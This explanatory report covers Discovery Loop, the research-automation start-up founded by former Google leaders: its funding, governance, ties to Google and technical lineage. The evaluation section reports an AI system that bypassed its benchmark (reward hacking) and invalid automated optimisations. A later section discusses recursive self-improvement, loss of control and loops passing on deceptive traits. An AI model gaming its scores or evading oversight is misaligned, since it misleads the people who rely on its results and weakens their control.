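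Google did not name a successor to Ghemawat either. He did not run a division, so his departure left no obvious vacancy. Google lost an engineer who could find faults in very large systems and had known many of those systems from the beginning. He and Dean had written down some of what they knew in *Performance Hints*, a guide to making software faster.

Their systems do not depend on them from day to day, because other engineers have maintained and changed the technology for years. Those engineers replaced GFS with Colossus and developed Flume as a successor to MapReduce. In 2014 Urs Hölzle, who then ran Google's infrastructure, said the company no longer really used MapReduce, although Dean describes it as still in extensive use. Google still runs Bigtable and Spanner and sells both to cloud customers, and its TPUs are now several generations past the first.

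The departure of Dean and Ghemawat puts Google's new designs at more risk than its existing systems. The two men repeatedly noticed when the company was about to outgrow its technology, then helped build what came next. Google has kept some access to that skill through the joint research with Discovery Loop that Pichai announced in August, but it no longer decides what they work on.

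## The founding and funding of Discovery Loop

According to GeekWire and The Next Web, Dean told Steven Levy of Wired that the four founders of Discovery Loop settled on their plan only a few weeks before they left Google. When they announced the company on 5 August 2026, they had investors, a law firm and a promise of computing power from Google, but no employees and no office. By 2 December the company had 43 staff and had raised $1.2 billion.

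### From idea to company

Dean had been interested in the subject since at least June, when he advised graduates of the University of Washington to work on "developing tools that accelerate scientific discovery and engineering" and told them that small groups could build software with an enormous impact. He had also invested in start-ups while he worked at Google. Fortune (2025) reported that some of them applied AI to biology, chemistry and genomics, and that another, Perplexity, competed with Google's search engine.

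The four founders showed a set of slides to a handful of venture capital firms. One was Radical Ventures, whose co-founder Jordan Jacobs wrote in the week of the launch that the team had presented to his firm "just a few weeks back" (Jacobs, in *Radical Reads*). One slide listed people from the founders' teams who had gone on to start their own companies. The founders chose Radical and Khosla Ventures to lead their first round.

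Google must also have known about the plan before 5 August, because Pichai's memo that day described Google's investment and its supply of computing power. The founders therefore left with Google's cooperation.

The dates also support Google's statement that Hassabis's move and Dean's departure were not connected. Semafor reported that Hassabis had been withdrawing from his job for at least a year, so he is very unlikely to have been reacting to a company its founders planned that summer. The founders may have heard that he was about to step down, but Dean did not mention it in the remarks that GeekWire and Axios reported.

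Dean told The New York Times that leaving a public company gave him more leeway to focus on scientific discovery, according to Axios. The founders, who have worked together for 14 to 30 years, also wanted a small team. On the company's website, they imagine "a handful of people" doing research faster and better than today's massive teams.

Money may also have mattered, although Dean did not give it as a reason. Founders usually keep most of the shares after a first round, so at the valuation of about $10 billion reported in August, the founders' combined stakes would have been worth billions of dollars.

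### Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le

Dean is chief executive. He and Ghemawat are best known for computing systems, and Vinyals and Le for the neural networks that run on them. Vinyals and Le had worked together since at least 2014, when they and Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI, published a new way to translate text.

Neural networks of the time worked well when their input and output had a fixed size, but a sentence can be any length. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, solved this with two networks of a type called long short-term memory, which process a sequence one item at a time. The first network reads the English sentence and turns it into a list of 8,000 numbers, *v*. The second uses the list to write the French translation one word at a time, until it produces a marker that ends the sentence. As in WaveNet, the probability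 of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its parts, but each word of the translation *y* of a sentence *x* also depends on *v*:

*p*(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ | *x*) = ∏ *p*(*y*ₜ | *v*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

The researchers trained the networks on 12 million pairs of sentences, which took about ten days on eight graphics chips. Feeding in the English words in reverse order raised a single model's score from 25.9 to 30.6 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches one made by a person. Reversal put the first words of the English sentence close to the first words of the translation, so the connection between them was easier to learn. Five models together scored 34.8, compared with 33.3 for a conventional system that translated phrase by phrase. The best system of the day scored 37.0, but it had taken years of specialised work, while the new method needed little knowledge of language.

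Le and Barret Zoph also introduced neural architecture search in 2016, a method for getting computers to design neural networks. One network proposes a design, a computer trains and tests it, and the first network learns from the score which designs to favour. Discovery Loop aims to automate a similar cycle for research in general. Le also co-wrote the 2022 paper that introduced chain-of-thought prompting and showed that language models solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps.

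Vinyals worked on translation before he co-led AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in 2019 at StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players cannot see the whole map. He was also a senior author on AlphaCode, which writes programs for coding competitions, before he became a co-lead of Gemini, a general-purpose model.

Vinyals contributed to AlphaFold, but several websites also wrongly credit him with leading it. Noqta, for example, calls him a "lead researcher" on it. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, the main paper on the system, lists John Jumper first and Vinyals 30th among its 34 authors. The mistake may come from Discovery Loop's website, which includes AlphaFold in a long list of things the four founders achieved "between us". Jacobs and Rosenberg repeated the claim on behalf of Radical in *Our Investment in Discovery Loop*.

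AlphaFold's developers trained it by following a method that Le and colleagues had developed for recognising images. They had a first version predict the structures of about 356,000 proteins, then used those predictions as most of the training examples for the final version.

### The arrangement with Google

Google is an investor in Discovery Loop and its cloud supplier, and will collaborate with it on what Pichai called "a research framework for ML systems and related infrastructure advances". According to GeekWire, Google will supply computing power for at least the first year. Wilson Sonsini (2026), the law firm that advised Discovery Loop, called the arrangement a "long-term partnership".

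Pichai did not explain what the research framework was. He may have meant shared software for running machine learning experiments on large numbers of chips, which would suit the people who built TensorFlow and Pathways, or an agreement on how the two companies would do research together. The announcements left out the size of Google's investment, the price of the computing and who would own any joint inventions.

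Discovery Loop gets computing power when even Google's own researchers are short of it. The founders want to run thousands of experiments at once, and a new company could not build a data centre for that in its first year. The founders also know Google's TPUs well.

Google gains a share of any profits and a large cloud customer, which may return some of Google's investment by paying for computing. Google also keeps a link to Dean and Ghemawat, which could be valuable if it ever wants to rehire them, as it did Shazeer in 2024.

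Google has conflicting interests in Discovery Loop because the start-up is beginning with machine learning research, which Google DeepMind is also trying to automate. Google wants the start-up to succeed because it owns shares in it, but might prefer to succeed first. It can also influence the result because it rents TPUs to Discovery Loop, which Kavukcuoglu then cannot use for Gemini. If chips are still scarce after the first year, Google could charge more for them or give its own teams priority.

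Discovery Loop can reduce this risk by making its software easy to move to another supplier. Dean (2026), in *Our Seed Round*, wrote that the company had built its own file system and cluster scheduling software, which gave it control over when and where experiments ran. That may help it use other clouds, but programs tuned for TPUs usually need more work before they run well on Nvidia's chips.

Information is another possible source of conflict. An investor often receives regular reports on a company's finances and plans, and a cloud supplier knows how much computing its customer uses, even if the contract forbids it to look at the customer's data. Google could therefore learn a good deal about a competitor's progress. Discovery Loop's founders, in turn, know how Google built Gemini and which of its researchers they would most like to hire. Dean did not say how many of the 43 staff came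 from Google.

Google has handled a similar conflict before. It owns shares in Anthropic and sells it computing power, and Anthropic has still produced models that rank above Gemini. Alphabet also invests in companies with related aims. Its venture capital arm, GV, held talks about leading an investment in Recursive, a start-up founded by the AI researcher Richard Socher to build more advanced AI systems, according to Telecomlive's *Star AI researcher’s new lab in talks for $4 billion valuation*. Google therefore seems to treat its stake in Discovery Loop partly as insurance in case someone else automates research first.

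Some other investors also have ties to Alphabet. John Hennessy, who invested as an individual, became chair of Alphabet's board in 2018. John Doerr, the investor behind Doerr Capital, joined Google's board in 1999. An Alphabet director who owns part of Discovery Loop has a personal interest in the terms on which Google supplies it.

### What Delaware law requires

Discovery Loop, Inc. is a public benefit corporation under the law of Delaware, the state where many American companies are legally registered. OpenAI has taken the same form, as NYU Law's *2025 2026 Grunin Tepper Report* (2026) describes. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, such a company's certificate of incorporation (its founding document, or charter) must name at least one specific public benefit that the company will promote. Its directors must then balance:

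- the financial interests of the shareholders;
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the public benefit named in the charter.

The law does not specify how much weight directors must give each of these. A court will accept a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no personal conflict of interest, unless it was one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict, so a founder with a very large stake can legally vote for the more profitable option.

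The law also protects directors who give up some profit for the public benefit. This fits the reason Dean gave The New York Times for leaving. Discovery Loop's board could choose a scientifically important project over a more lucrative one, and shareholders would have a hard time winning a lawsuit over that choice.

The public cannot enforce any of this. The directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is supposed to help, and only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue over the balance. For a company listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Open Casebook points out that Delaware sets no such minimum for shareholders who sue on behalf of an ordinary corporation, so the directors of a public benefit corporation are harder to hold to account in this respect.

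At a valuation of $10 billion, 2% of Discovery Loop would be worth $200 million. Few of the individual investors are likely to own that much, though several could act together. The founders and the largest funds are the most likely to reach the threshold. Alphabet may also reach it, which would make Google one of the few parties able to sue Discovery Loop for neglecting its public purpose.

The company must report to shareholders at least every two years on its goals for the public benefit, how it measures them and how well it has met them. It does not have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

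Contrary to another claim by Noqta, investors with enough votes can legally push a public benefit corporation away from its mission. Delaware used to have special voting rules for certain mergers and charter changes. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) includes these rules, and a guide hosted by the Association of American Law Schools (AALS, 2021) refers to a two-thirds vote. Current law has replaced them with the ordinary rules, so the board and a majority of the voting shares can normally remove the public benefit from the charter, unless the charter sets a stricter requirement.

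At the launch, Dean described the company's mission as automating "machine learning, science, and engineering to accelerate discoveries and progress". According to its website, the founders want AI to be a "deeply positive, empowering force for humanity". Neither statement quotes the charter, which binds the directors. If the charter uses similar words, the stated public benefit will seldom restrict the company, because almost any product it sells could be said to speed up research. The directors' duty to people affected by the company's conduct would matter more, for example if they had to decide whether a system that improves other AI models was safe to sell.

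Some AI companies have added controls that the law does not require. Anthropic gave a trust the power to elect some of its directors, and OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the board of its for-profit company. Discovery Loop's website and Dean's December post do not describe anything similar. They also do not name the directors or state whether Google or the lead investors have board seats.

### The $1.2 billion seed round

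In August, Dean expected to close Discovery Loop's seed round, its first substantial sale of shares, "over the next few weeks". Business Insider reported that month that the company was in talks to raise about $1 billion at a valuation of around $10 billion, and in September that it was seeking a valuation of about $50 billion. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company that cited both reports, found no confirmed valuation by mid-November.

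On 2 December Dean announced that the round had closed at $1.2 billion and was "oversubscribed", meaning investors had offered more than the company accepted. Radical and Khosla led it, and Lightspeed, Kleiner Perkins, Doerr Capital and Alphabet took part. More than 200 individuals also invested, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li and Raquel Urtasun, the biochemist Jennifer Doudna, and Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet.

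These names show how highly other scientists regard the founders, but several of the investors have close ties to them. Hinton worked with Dean at Google for years. Li is a scientific partner at Radical, which has also invested in her company, World Labs. Vinyals has joined LeCun's new venture fund, according to *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026).

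Stanciuc noted that Discovery Loop did not disclose its valuation. If the reported valuations include the new money, the investors bought 12% of the company at $10 billion or 2.4% at $50 billion. The lower valuation is more likely for this round, because the amount raised is close to what Business Insider reported in August and the same two firms led the round. The $50 billion may have been the founders' hope for a later round. The $1.2 billion figure for the amount raised comes from the company, and Reuters' *AI startup Discovery Loop raises US$1.2 billion* (2026) attributed it accordingly.

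The round comes to about $28 million for each of the 43 staff. The company will probably spend much of the money on computing, since it plans to stay small. Dean wrote that thousands of people had applied within 24 hours of the launch, and that the founders held more than 400 in-person interviews, mostly at a café, before they had an office. The company now works from Palo Alto, California. Three of the staff have won the ACM Prize in Computing, including Dean and Ghemawat, who shared it when it had an earlier name. Discovery Loop was still hiring in December, and had begun to show early results to a small group of companies.

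### Other large first rounds

A first round of $1 billion was extraordinary until recently, but well-known AI researchers have raised several since 2024.

| Company | Best-known founder | First round | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI | $1 billion, September 2024 | $5 billion |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati, formerly chief technology officer of OpenAI | Close to $2 billion, as expected in April 2025 | – |
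| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist of Meta | $1.03 billion, March 2026 | – |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, formerly chief scientist of Google | $1.2 billion, December 2026 | Not disclosed; about $10 billion under discussion in August |

Tong and Hu, writing for Reuters in April 2025, attributed the $1 billion Sutskever raised to his reputation in the field. Discovery Loop also raised its money largely on its founders' reputations. Its lead investors committed before it had any staff, and Jacobs and Rosenberg's explanation of Radical's investment was mostly about the founders' past work. The three researchers who wrote the 2014 translation paper have now each helped start a company that raised at least $1 billion in its first round.

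Discovery Loop's round is slightly larger than those of Safe Superintelligence and AMI Labs. Its reported valuation is more unusual, at twice Safe Superintelligence's at the same stage. Investors have since become used to higher valuations. Five months after its first round, Safe Superintelligence had no revenue but was in talks to be valued at $20 billion or more, according to Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion*. FutureSearch cites reports that Thinking Machines had sought a $50 billion valuation in 2026 and was settling for about $45 billion.

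Discovery Loop also has a more direct route to its first product than a laboratory that must reach superintelligence before it sells anything. It can use its tools on its own research and then offer them to other companies. But Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are building similar tools for themselves and have far more than $1.2 billion to spend.

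## How Discovery Loop plans to automate research

Discovery Loop wants AI to propose experiments, build and run them, judge the results and choose what to try next. The company calls this repetitive part of research the experimental loop. On its website, it argues that science is slow because people go through the loop by hand, usually one experiment at a time. Its founders plan to have AI run thousands of experiments at once, starting with experiments on AI itself.

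Researchers have been automating parts of this cycle for about ten years, and Quoc Le co-wrote several of the main papers. Language models that can read results and write code have since made it possible to automate nearly all of it, though the hardest part is judging which results are real.

### The loop for a machine learning problem

Suppose a team wants to train a language model to the same quality with less computing power. One idea is to change the learning rate, which sets how much each correction changes the model's parameters. Discovery Loop has not published the design of its system, but a loop working on this problem would go through roughly these stages.

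| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | The goal, the current training program and the results of earlier experiments | A specific change, such as lowering the learning rate sooner | The AI suggests something people have already tried, or a change too small to detect |
| Build | The proposed change and the current program | A modified program | A bug alters something else as well, so the experiment tests the wrong thing |
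| Run | The modified program, training data and chips | A trained model and a record of its errors during training | The run crashes, or a small, cheap run gives a result that would not hold for a large model |
| Judge | The scores of the old and new models | A decision to accept, reject or repeat | Luck or a flawed test makes a useless change look good |
| Choose | All the results so far | The next experiment, or a decision to stop | The AI keeps refining a poor idea, or drops a good one after an unlucky run |

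Mistakes at the first two stages usually do little harm. If the modified program crashes, the AI can read the error message and try again. A program that runs but does the wrong thing is more dangerous, because it still produces a score.

Chance affects every score because training starts from random numbers, so running the same program twice produces slightly different models with slightly different scores. If a change improves the score by less than this variation, a single run cannot show whether it helped. A team can repeat the experiment, but each repeat uses chips that could have tested another idea.

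Most teams save money by trying changes on small models first. Some changes help only small models and others help only large ones, so a loop that relies on small models needs an occasional large run to check the results.

Reusing a test also makes it less reliable. Researchers test a model on data that they kept out of its training, but if a loop compares thousands of changes on the same data, the change that scores best may just happen to suit that data.

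### Why the company starts with machine learning

All five stages of a machine learning experiment can happen inside a computer. *Google just funded the startup its 4 best people left to build* (Dominguez, 2026) quotes Dean as saying that in many domains "you can fully computerize that whole loop". Machine learning also has plenty of numerical scores. Discovery Loop believes its approach will work on any problem in science or engineering with "measurable outcomes".

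The founders also want the company to be its own first customer. If the system finds a faster way to train a model, the company can use that method to make its next experiments cheaper. Dominguez also quotes Dean as saying that the rapid feedback from doing this was "the way to build something amazing".

After machine learning, the company plans to move on to hardware design, drugs, materials and clean energy. The slides the founders showed investors covered parts of nearly all 14 Grand Challenges for Engineering, a list from the US National Academy of Engineering that includes cheap solar power and clean water.

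The loop is much slower for a drug or a new material. AI can propose a molecule in seconds, but a chemist or a robot has to make it, and someone has to test it on cells, then animals, then people. Renting more chips does not speed up those steps. Judging the result is harder too, because a molecule that binds tightly to the right protein may still be toxic or break down in the body before it has any effect.

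Dean has described one way to move some of this work back onto computers. In a 2025 talk published as Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, he said that scientists in many fields rely on computationally demanding simulations, and that a neural network trained to imitate a simulation can give approximate answers about 300,000 times faster. A researcher could screen 10 million molecules over lunch instead of spending a year on the original simulation.

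A network trained this way also reproduces the simulation's errors and introduces others, so researchers still have to test the best candidates in a laboratory. Isomorphic Labs already uses computers to search for drugs, and five years after its founding it had yet to test one in people.

FutureSearch (2026) thought it unlikely that Discovery Loop would produce a breakthrough comparable to AlphaFold by the end of 2028. The forecasters pointed out that DeepMind, already an established laboratory, had needed about four years to develop an AI that could control the hot plasma in a tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor. They also based their forecast on the company having no staff besides its founders in October. Others soon joined, but new staff can do little to shorten the physical experiments.

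### From neural architecture search to AlphaEvolve

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Zoph and Le automated the design of neural networks. One network, the controller, designed another through a series of choices. For each layer of an image recognition network, it chose the number of filters (small pattern detectors) from 24, 36, 48 and 64, and their height and width from 1, 3, 5 and 7 pixels. A computer then built the network, trained it and measured its accuracy on images not used in training.

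The controller learned from the result by adjusting its own parameters θ in the direction

(*R* − *b*) ∇ log *P*(*a*; θ)

Here *a* is the design, *P*(*a*; θ) is the probability that the controller would produce it, *R* is a reward based on the design's accuracy, and *b* is a running average of earlier rewards. The controller became more likely to repeat the choices behind a design that did better than that average, and less likely to repeat them if the design did worse.

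The search trained 12,800 networks, up to 800 at a time on 800 graphics chips. The best one misclassified 3.65% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. That was 0.09 percentage points better than the previous best network of a similar design. The difference, 9 photographs out of 10,000, is small enough to be luck. The result still showed that a computer could match expert designers, although experts had chosen the training method and the options the computer could choose from.

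*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang, So and colleagues, 2020), which Le also co-wrote, removed most of those choices. The researchers gave the computer only basic mathematical operations and three empty functions for setting up a model, making a prediction and learning from an example. The search kept a population of programs. It repeatedly took a small random sample, copied the best program in it, changed the copy at random and removed the oldest program from the population.

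Good programs were extremely rare in this search, as few as one in 10^12 for some tasks. Even so, the computer rediscovered linear regression and then a two-layer neural network, including the standard method of training it. On simple tasks made from CIFAR-10 photographs, the best program it found was right 84.1% of the time, compared with 82.2% for a two-layer network designed by people. By 2020 researchers had far better image models than either, so the experiment mattered more as a demonstration than for the program it found.

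*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a related search, which found a new rule for adjusting a network's parameters during training. Other researchers could use the rule, named Lion, and it needs less memory than Adam, the usual one. The team searched on small problems and then had to filter out programs that failed on large ones. Le co-wrote the paper, as did Da Huang, who has reportedly joined Discovery Loop.

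These searches changed code without regard to its purpose. Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues (2025) replaced most of the blind guessing with language models in *AlphaEvolve*, a Google DeepMind system. A person provides a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may rewrite, and writes a function that scores the result. Gemini models read some of the best programs so far, along with their scores, and suggest changes. AlphaEvolve runs each new program and stores the good ones as examples for the next round.

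AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method for this case, from 1969, needed 49. Google also used AlphaEvolve to develop a new rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. The system also sped up an operation used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. The researchers had AlphaEvolve optimise the code for that operation on half of the typical input sizes and used the other half to check that the improvement carried over.

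They wrote that AlphaEvolve's main limitation was that it could only work on problems whose answers could be scored automatically. The scoring also had to be fast enough to run on a large number of programs.

### What AI agents could do by late 2026

AlphaEvolve needed a person to define the problem and write the scoring function. Newer agents can plan an investigation, write the code and interpret the results. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has published a small program called autoresearch that lets AI agents run such experiments, so a research loop no longer requires a large laboratory.

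Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how quickly the company's work has changed. Between 2023 and 2025, its staff asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the answers into their programs. Its agents can now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. The paper describes agents that build and train new models by themselves as still a future development.

Choosing experiments well matters because they are expensive. Zoph and Le trained thousands of networks partly because their controller started with no information about neural networks. A model that can rule out most bad ideas in advance needs far fewer runs.

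Discovery Loop plans to use frontier models, but its competitors can use them too, so proposing good experiments will not by itself give the company an advantage. Its founders' experience is more likely to help it run experiments cheaply and check them properly.

### Why evaluation limits the loop

In a hypothetical example, an AI proposes 1,000 changes to a training program. Ten are real improvements, and the test detects all ten. The test also wrongly passes 5% of the other 990, which do nothing useful.

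| | Passes the test | Fails the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvements | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Useless changes | About 50 | About 940 | 990 |
| Total | About 60 | About 940 | 1,000 |

The loop accepts about 60 changes, and only 10 of them are real. A test that is right about 95% of useless changes sounds reliable, but there are so many useless changes that its mistakes outnumber the improvements by five to one. In general, the share of accepted changes that are real is

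*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of proposals that are real improvements, *d* is the share of those that the test detects, and *f* is the share of useless changes that it wrongly passes. In the example this comes to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%.

Under this formula, the share of accepted changes that are real stays the same however many proposals the AI makes. If it makes 10,000 proposals of the same quality, the loop accepts about 600 changes and 100 of them are real, which is still 17%. Running thousands of experiments in parallel therefore increases improvements and mistakes in the same proportion.

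With better proposals, a larger share of the accepted changes would be real improvements. If 100 of the 1,000 changes were real improvements, the loop would accept about 145 changes, and more than two thirds of them would be real. But a loop uses up the easy improvements first, so the share of real ones may fall as it goes on.

Testing the 60 accepted changes a second time would help even more. If the mistakes were due to chance, only two or three of the useless changes would pass again, and about 80% of the remaining changes would be real improvements. But retesting does not help if the test itself is flawed, because a change that exploits the flaw will pass every time.

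This has already happened. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented an AI system that was supposed to write much faster code for Nvidia's chips. According to FutureSearch (2026), Sakana later published a post-mortem documenting that the system had bypassed the benchmark. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that the AI gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. FutureSearch also cites an evaluation that found 16% of the optimisations made by AutoSOTA, another automated research system, were invalid.

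Mistakes also build up, because each accepted change becomes part of the program that the next experiment starts from. Fifty useless changes make the program longer and harder to understand, and some may interfere with later improvements. Dean has seen a similar problem among volunteer programmers, who add code much more slowly than AI agents can. In a conversation at Stanford on 7 August, reported in Huxiu's *Jeff Dean离开Google后首亮相* (2026), he described a TensorFlow folder where outside developers could add their own code. It soon held five or ten ways of doing the same thing, and users could not tell which to choose.

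A careful laboratory would keep some tests hidden from the AI, confirm important results on larger models and have people read the code behind the biggest gains. These checks take time and computing power, so once proposals are easy to produce, a laboratory can only progress as fast as it can check them.

### What Discovery Loop reported in December

Discovery Loop spent its first days building software for experiments. It wrote its own file system, scheduling software, version control system (which records every change to a program), and coding harness (which gives AI models tools to write and run code). Dean wrote in December that the company now had complete control over how people and agents write experiments and code changes, and could use the results to improve its systems automatically.

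This is a sensible place to start because, if many agents change the same program at once, the company can't repeat an experiment without knowing exactly which version produced the result. Dean told his Stanford audience in August that researchers used to have this problem with each other's papers. The papers never included every detail, so two people could implement the same method and get very different performance.

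Dean also announced that the company had run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", in which agents worked on its models, its infrastructure and smaller problems whose solutions it expects to need later. He did not define a loop, so the term could mean a single experiment that takes a few minutes or a long series of experiments. BNN Bloomberg (2026) carried a Reuters report that attributed the number to the company.

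The number comes to about 300 loops a week since the launch. Zoph and Le trained more than twice as many networks in one search ten years ago, so the count is not impressive by itself. Each of Discovery Loop's runs may involve much more, since an agent can rewrite a whole program, while the 2016 controller chose from a short list of options. But Dean did not report how many loops led to a change that the company kept, how much its models improved or how often a person had to step in. The number of loops that led to a lasting change would matter most, along with the share of accepted changes that held up in a second test.

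His other main claim was that, "based on various metrics", Discovery Loop was at least ten times as productive per person as anything the team had seen elsewhere. He did not name the metrics or the organisations he was comparing it with. Counting lines of code or experiments would favour a company whose agents produce large numbers of both.

The founders have spent most of their careers at Google, so "elsewhere" probably includes it. Google has billions of users and decades of code to look after, which slows its engineers down whatever tools they use. Discovery Loop started with new code and no customers, and picked its staff from thousands of applicants, so it could have been several times as productive as Google without automating anything.

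Anthropic makes a similar claim but states more clearly what it counted and which period it used for comparison. The company wrote that its engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, but the claim does show that large gains in output are no longer unusual at AI companies.

Discovery Loop had published no research by mid-November, according to FutureSearch. In his December post, Dean wrote, "It's early, but we're starting to close the loop." The post included no technical results and did not name the companies that had seen early results.

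FutureSearch expected Discovery Loop's first public result to be a narrow improvement, such as faster code for one operation or a better way to train a model. It gave a 25% chance that the company would publish a result produced mainly by its automated loop by 20 May 2027, and put the median date in mid-September 2027. The forecasters thought it would be hard to prove that the loop had produced the result, because skilled researchers using ordinary coding agents could have made the same improvement. The company could address that doubt by releasing the code, the record of failed attempts and the number of hours people spent on the problem.

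### The concern about AI that improves AI

A loop that improves its own models could lead to recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic defines as an AI system being able to design and develop its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that no system can do this yet and that the outcome is not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) mentioned the founding of Discovery Loop while discussing the possible beginning of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI would change the world faster than people could understand or control.

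One reason for concern is that if AI systems produced a new generation every few weeks, people would have little time to test each one before it started work on the next. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that Anthropic had warned that people might lose control of such systems, and in June had asked AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown.

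Evaluation is another concern, because a loop keeps the changes that raise its score, and a model's speed or accuracy is much easier to score than its honesty. A change that made a model slightly better at coding and slightly more willing to deceive people could pass every test. The model would then help design its successor and might pass on the flaw. An automated laboratory could also study safety, but its loop would work less well there because many of the important results are hard to measure.

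The gains from self-improvement were modest until recently. Novikov and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had contributed moderately to its own successors and that each round of feedback took months. Chips also limit self-improvement, because an AI with ten times as many good ideas still has to train models to test them. Discovery Loop rents its chips and has far fewer than Google or Anthropic can use, so it is unlikely to reach full recursive self-improvement before they do.

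However, the evidence from AlphaEvolve is already dated, and Kavukcuoglu now credits recursive self-improvement for much of Gemini 4's progress. Discovery Loop also plans to offer its tools to others. If a large AI laboratory bought them, the small company's methods could speed up research on far more chips than the company has.

On 30 November, two days before Dean's post, Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Anthropic may lengthen the wait later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that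 the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, including whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compared AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thought Amodei was offering to slow down to 85 when the driver needed to stop. Even if Claude took six more generations to reach a dangerous level once recursive self-improvement had begun, which he considered an optimistic assumption, the waits would add only 12 weeks in total.

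Anthropic's pledge does not restrict Discovery Loop, which could use a new Claude model for AI research as soon as Anthropic sold it access. A law that applied only to developers of frontier models might not cover the company either. The testing plan that Hassabis proposed in July would require testing for any Discovery Loop model that scored above the threshold, but not for a new training method that the company sold to another laboratory. Google DeepMind's safety framework covered the founders' work on Gemini but no longer applies to what they build.

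Neither Discovery Loop's website at launch nor Dean's December post mentioned safety tests or any limit on how far agents may change the company's models. Dean has discussed the subject elsewhere. Huxiu lists recursive self-improvement among the topics of his Stanford conversation with Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor who specialises in AI and computer security. He also co-wrote *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024), which warned that AI could do great harm as well as good. The paper rejected both a hands-off approach and excessive regulation, and asked AI developers to work deliberately for the common good. One co-author, John Hennessy, has since invested in Discovery Loop.

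## How investors and analysts reacted

Alphabet's shares closed 4.05% lower on 5 August 2026, cutting the company's value by about $180 billion. Most of the fall came within half an hour of Google's announcement. The financial press mainly blamed the departure of Dean and his colleagues, and analysts disagreed about whether investors had overreacted.

### The share price on 5 and 6 August

The blog post with the memos from Pichai and Hassabis is time-stamped 16:00 UTC, noon in New York. The Wall Street Journal reported Dean's departure at about the same time. Alphabet's shares had been up by as much as 1.8% earlier in the day, according to Mark (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO and four other AI leaders step down*, a repost of a Barron's report. At 12:17 p.m., Investing.com's *Alphabet shares fall 5% as AI pioneer Jeff Dean exits* (2026) reported a session low of 5.4% below the previous close.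 At 12:25 p.m., Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) reported the shares down 4.08%, and they closed within ten cents of their price at that time.

| New York time | Alphabet share price | Change since 4 August close | S&P 500 over the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August, close | $375.35 | – | – |
| 5 August, high before the news | About $382 | +1.8% | – |
| 5 August, low reported at 12:17 p.m. | About $355 | −5.4% | – |
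| 5 August, 12:25 p.m. | $360.04 | −4.08% | +0.03% |
| 5 August, close | $360.13 | −4.05% | −0.17% |
| 6 August, close | $356.62 | −4.99% | −0.34% |

These prices are for GOOG, Alphabet's non-voting shares. GOOGL shares, which carry votes, fell by about the same percentage, to $362, according to Raghunath's *Alphabet Stock Tumbles Following Major AI Reshuffle and Executive Departure* (2026).

Reports of a 4% fall match the closing price, and reports of a 5% fall match the day's low. Investing.com published its headline when the shares were near that low. Nolan wrote that they had fallen "around 5%" at 2:43 p.m., more than an hour before the market closed.

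Alphabet's shares fell another 0.97% on 6 August, bringing the two-day fall to 5%. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* gave the departures as one reason for the second day's fall, but also mentioned a Bloomberg report that the company was preparing to sell about $25 billion of bonds. The S&P 500 fell 0.18% that day, according to CBA Newsroom's *Wall Street dips as investors weigh Iran talks and earnings* (2026).

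### The loss in dollars

Alphabet has roughly 12 billion shares, so at $375.35 each the company was worth about $4.5 trillion on the evening of 4 August. A 4.05% fall from that value is a loss of about $182 billion. *诺奖得主卸任、AI元老出走，谷歌市值一日蒸发1800亿美元* (刘 and 吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, similarly reports a loss of more than $180 billion.

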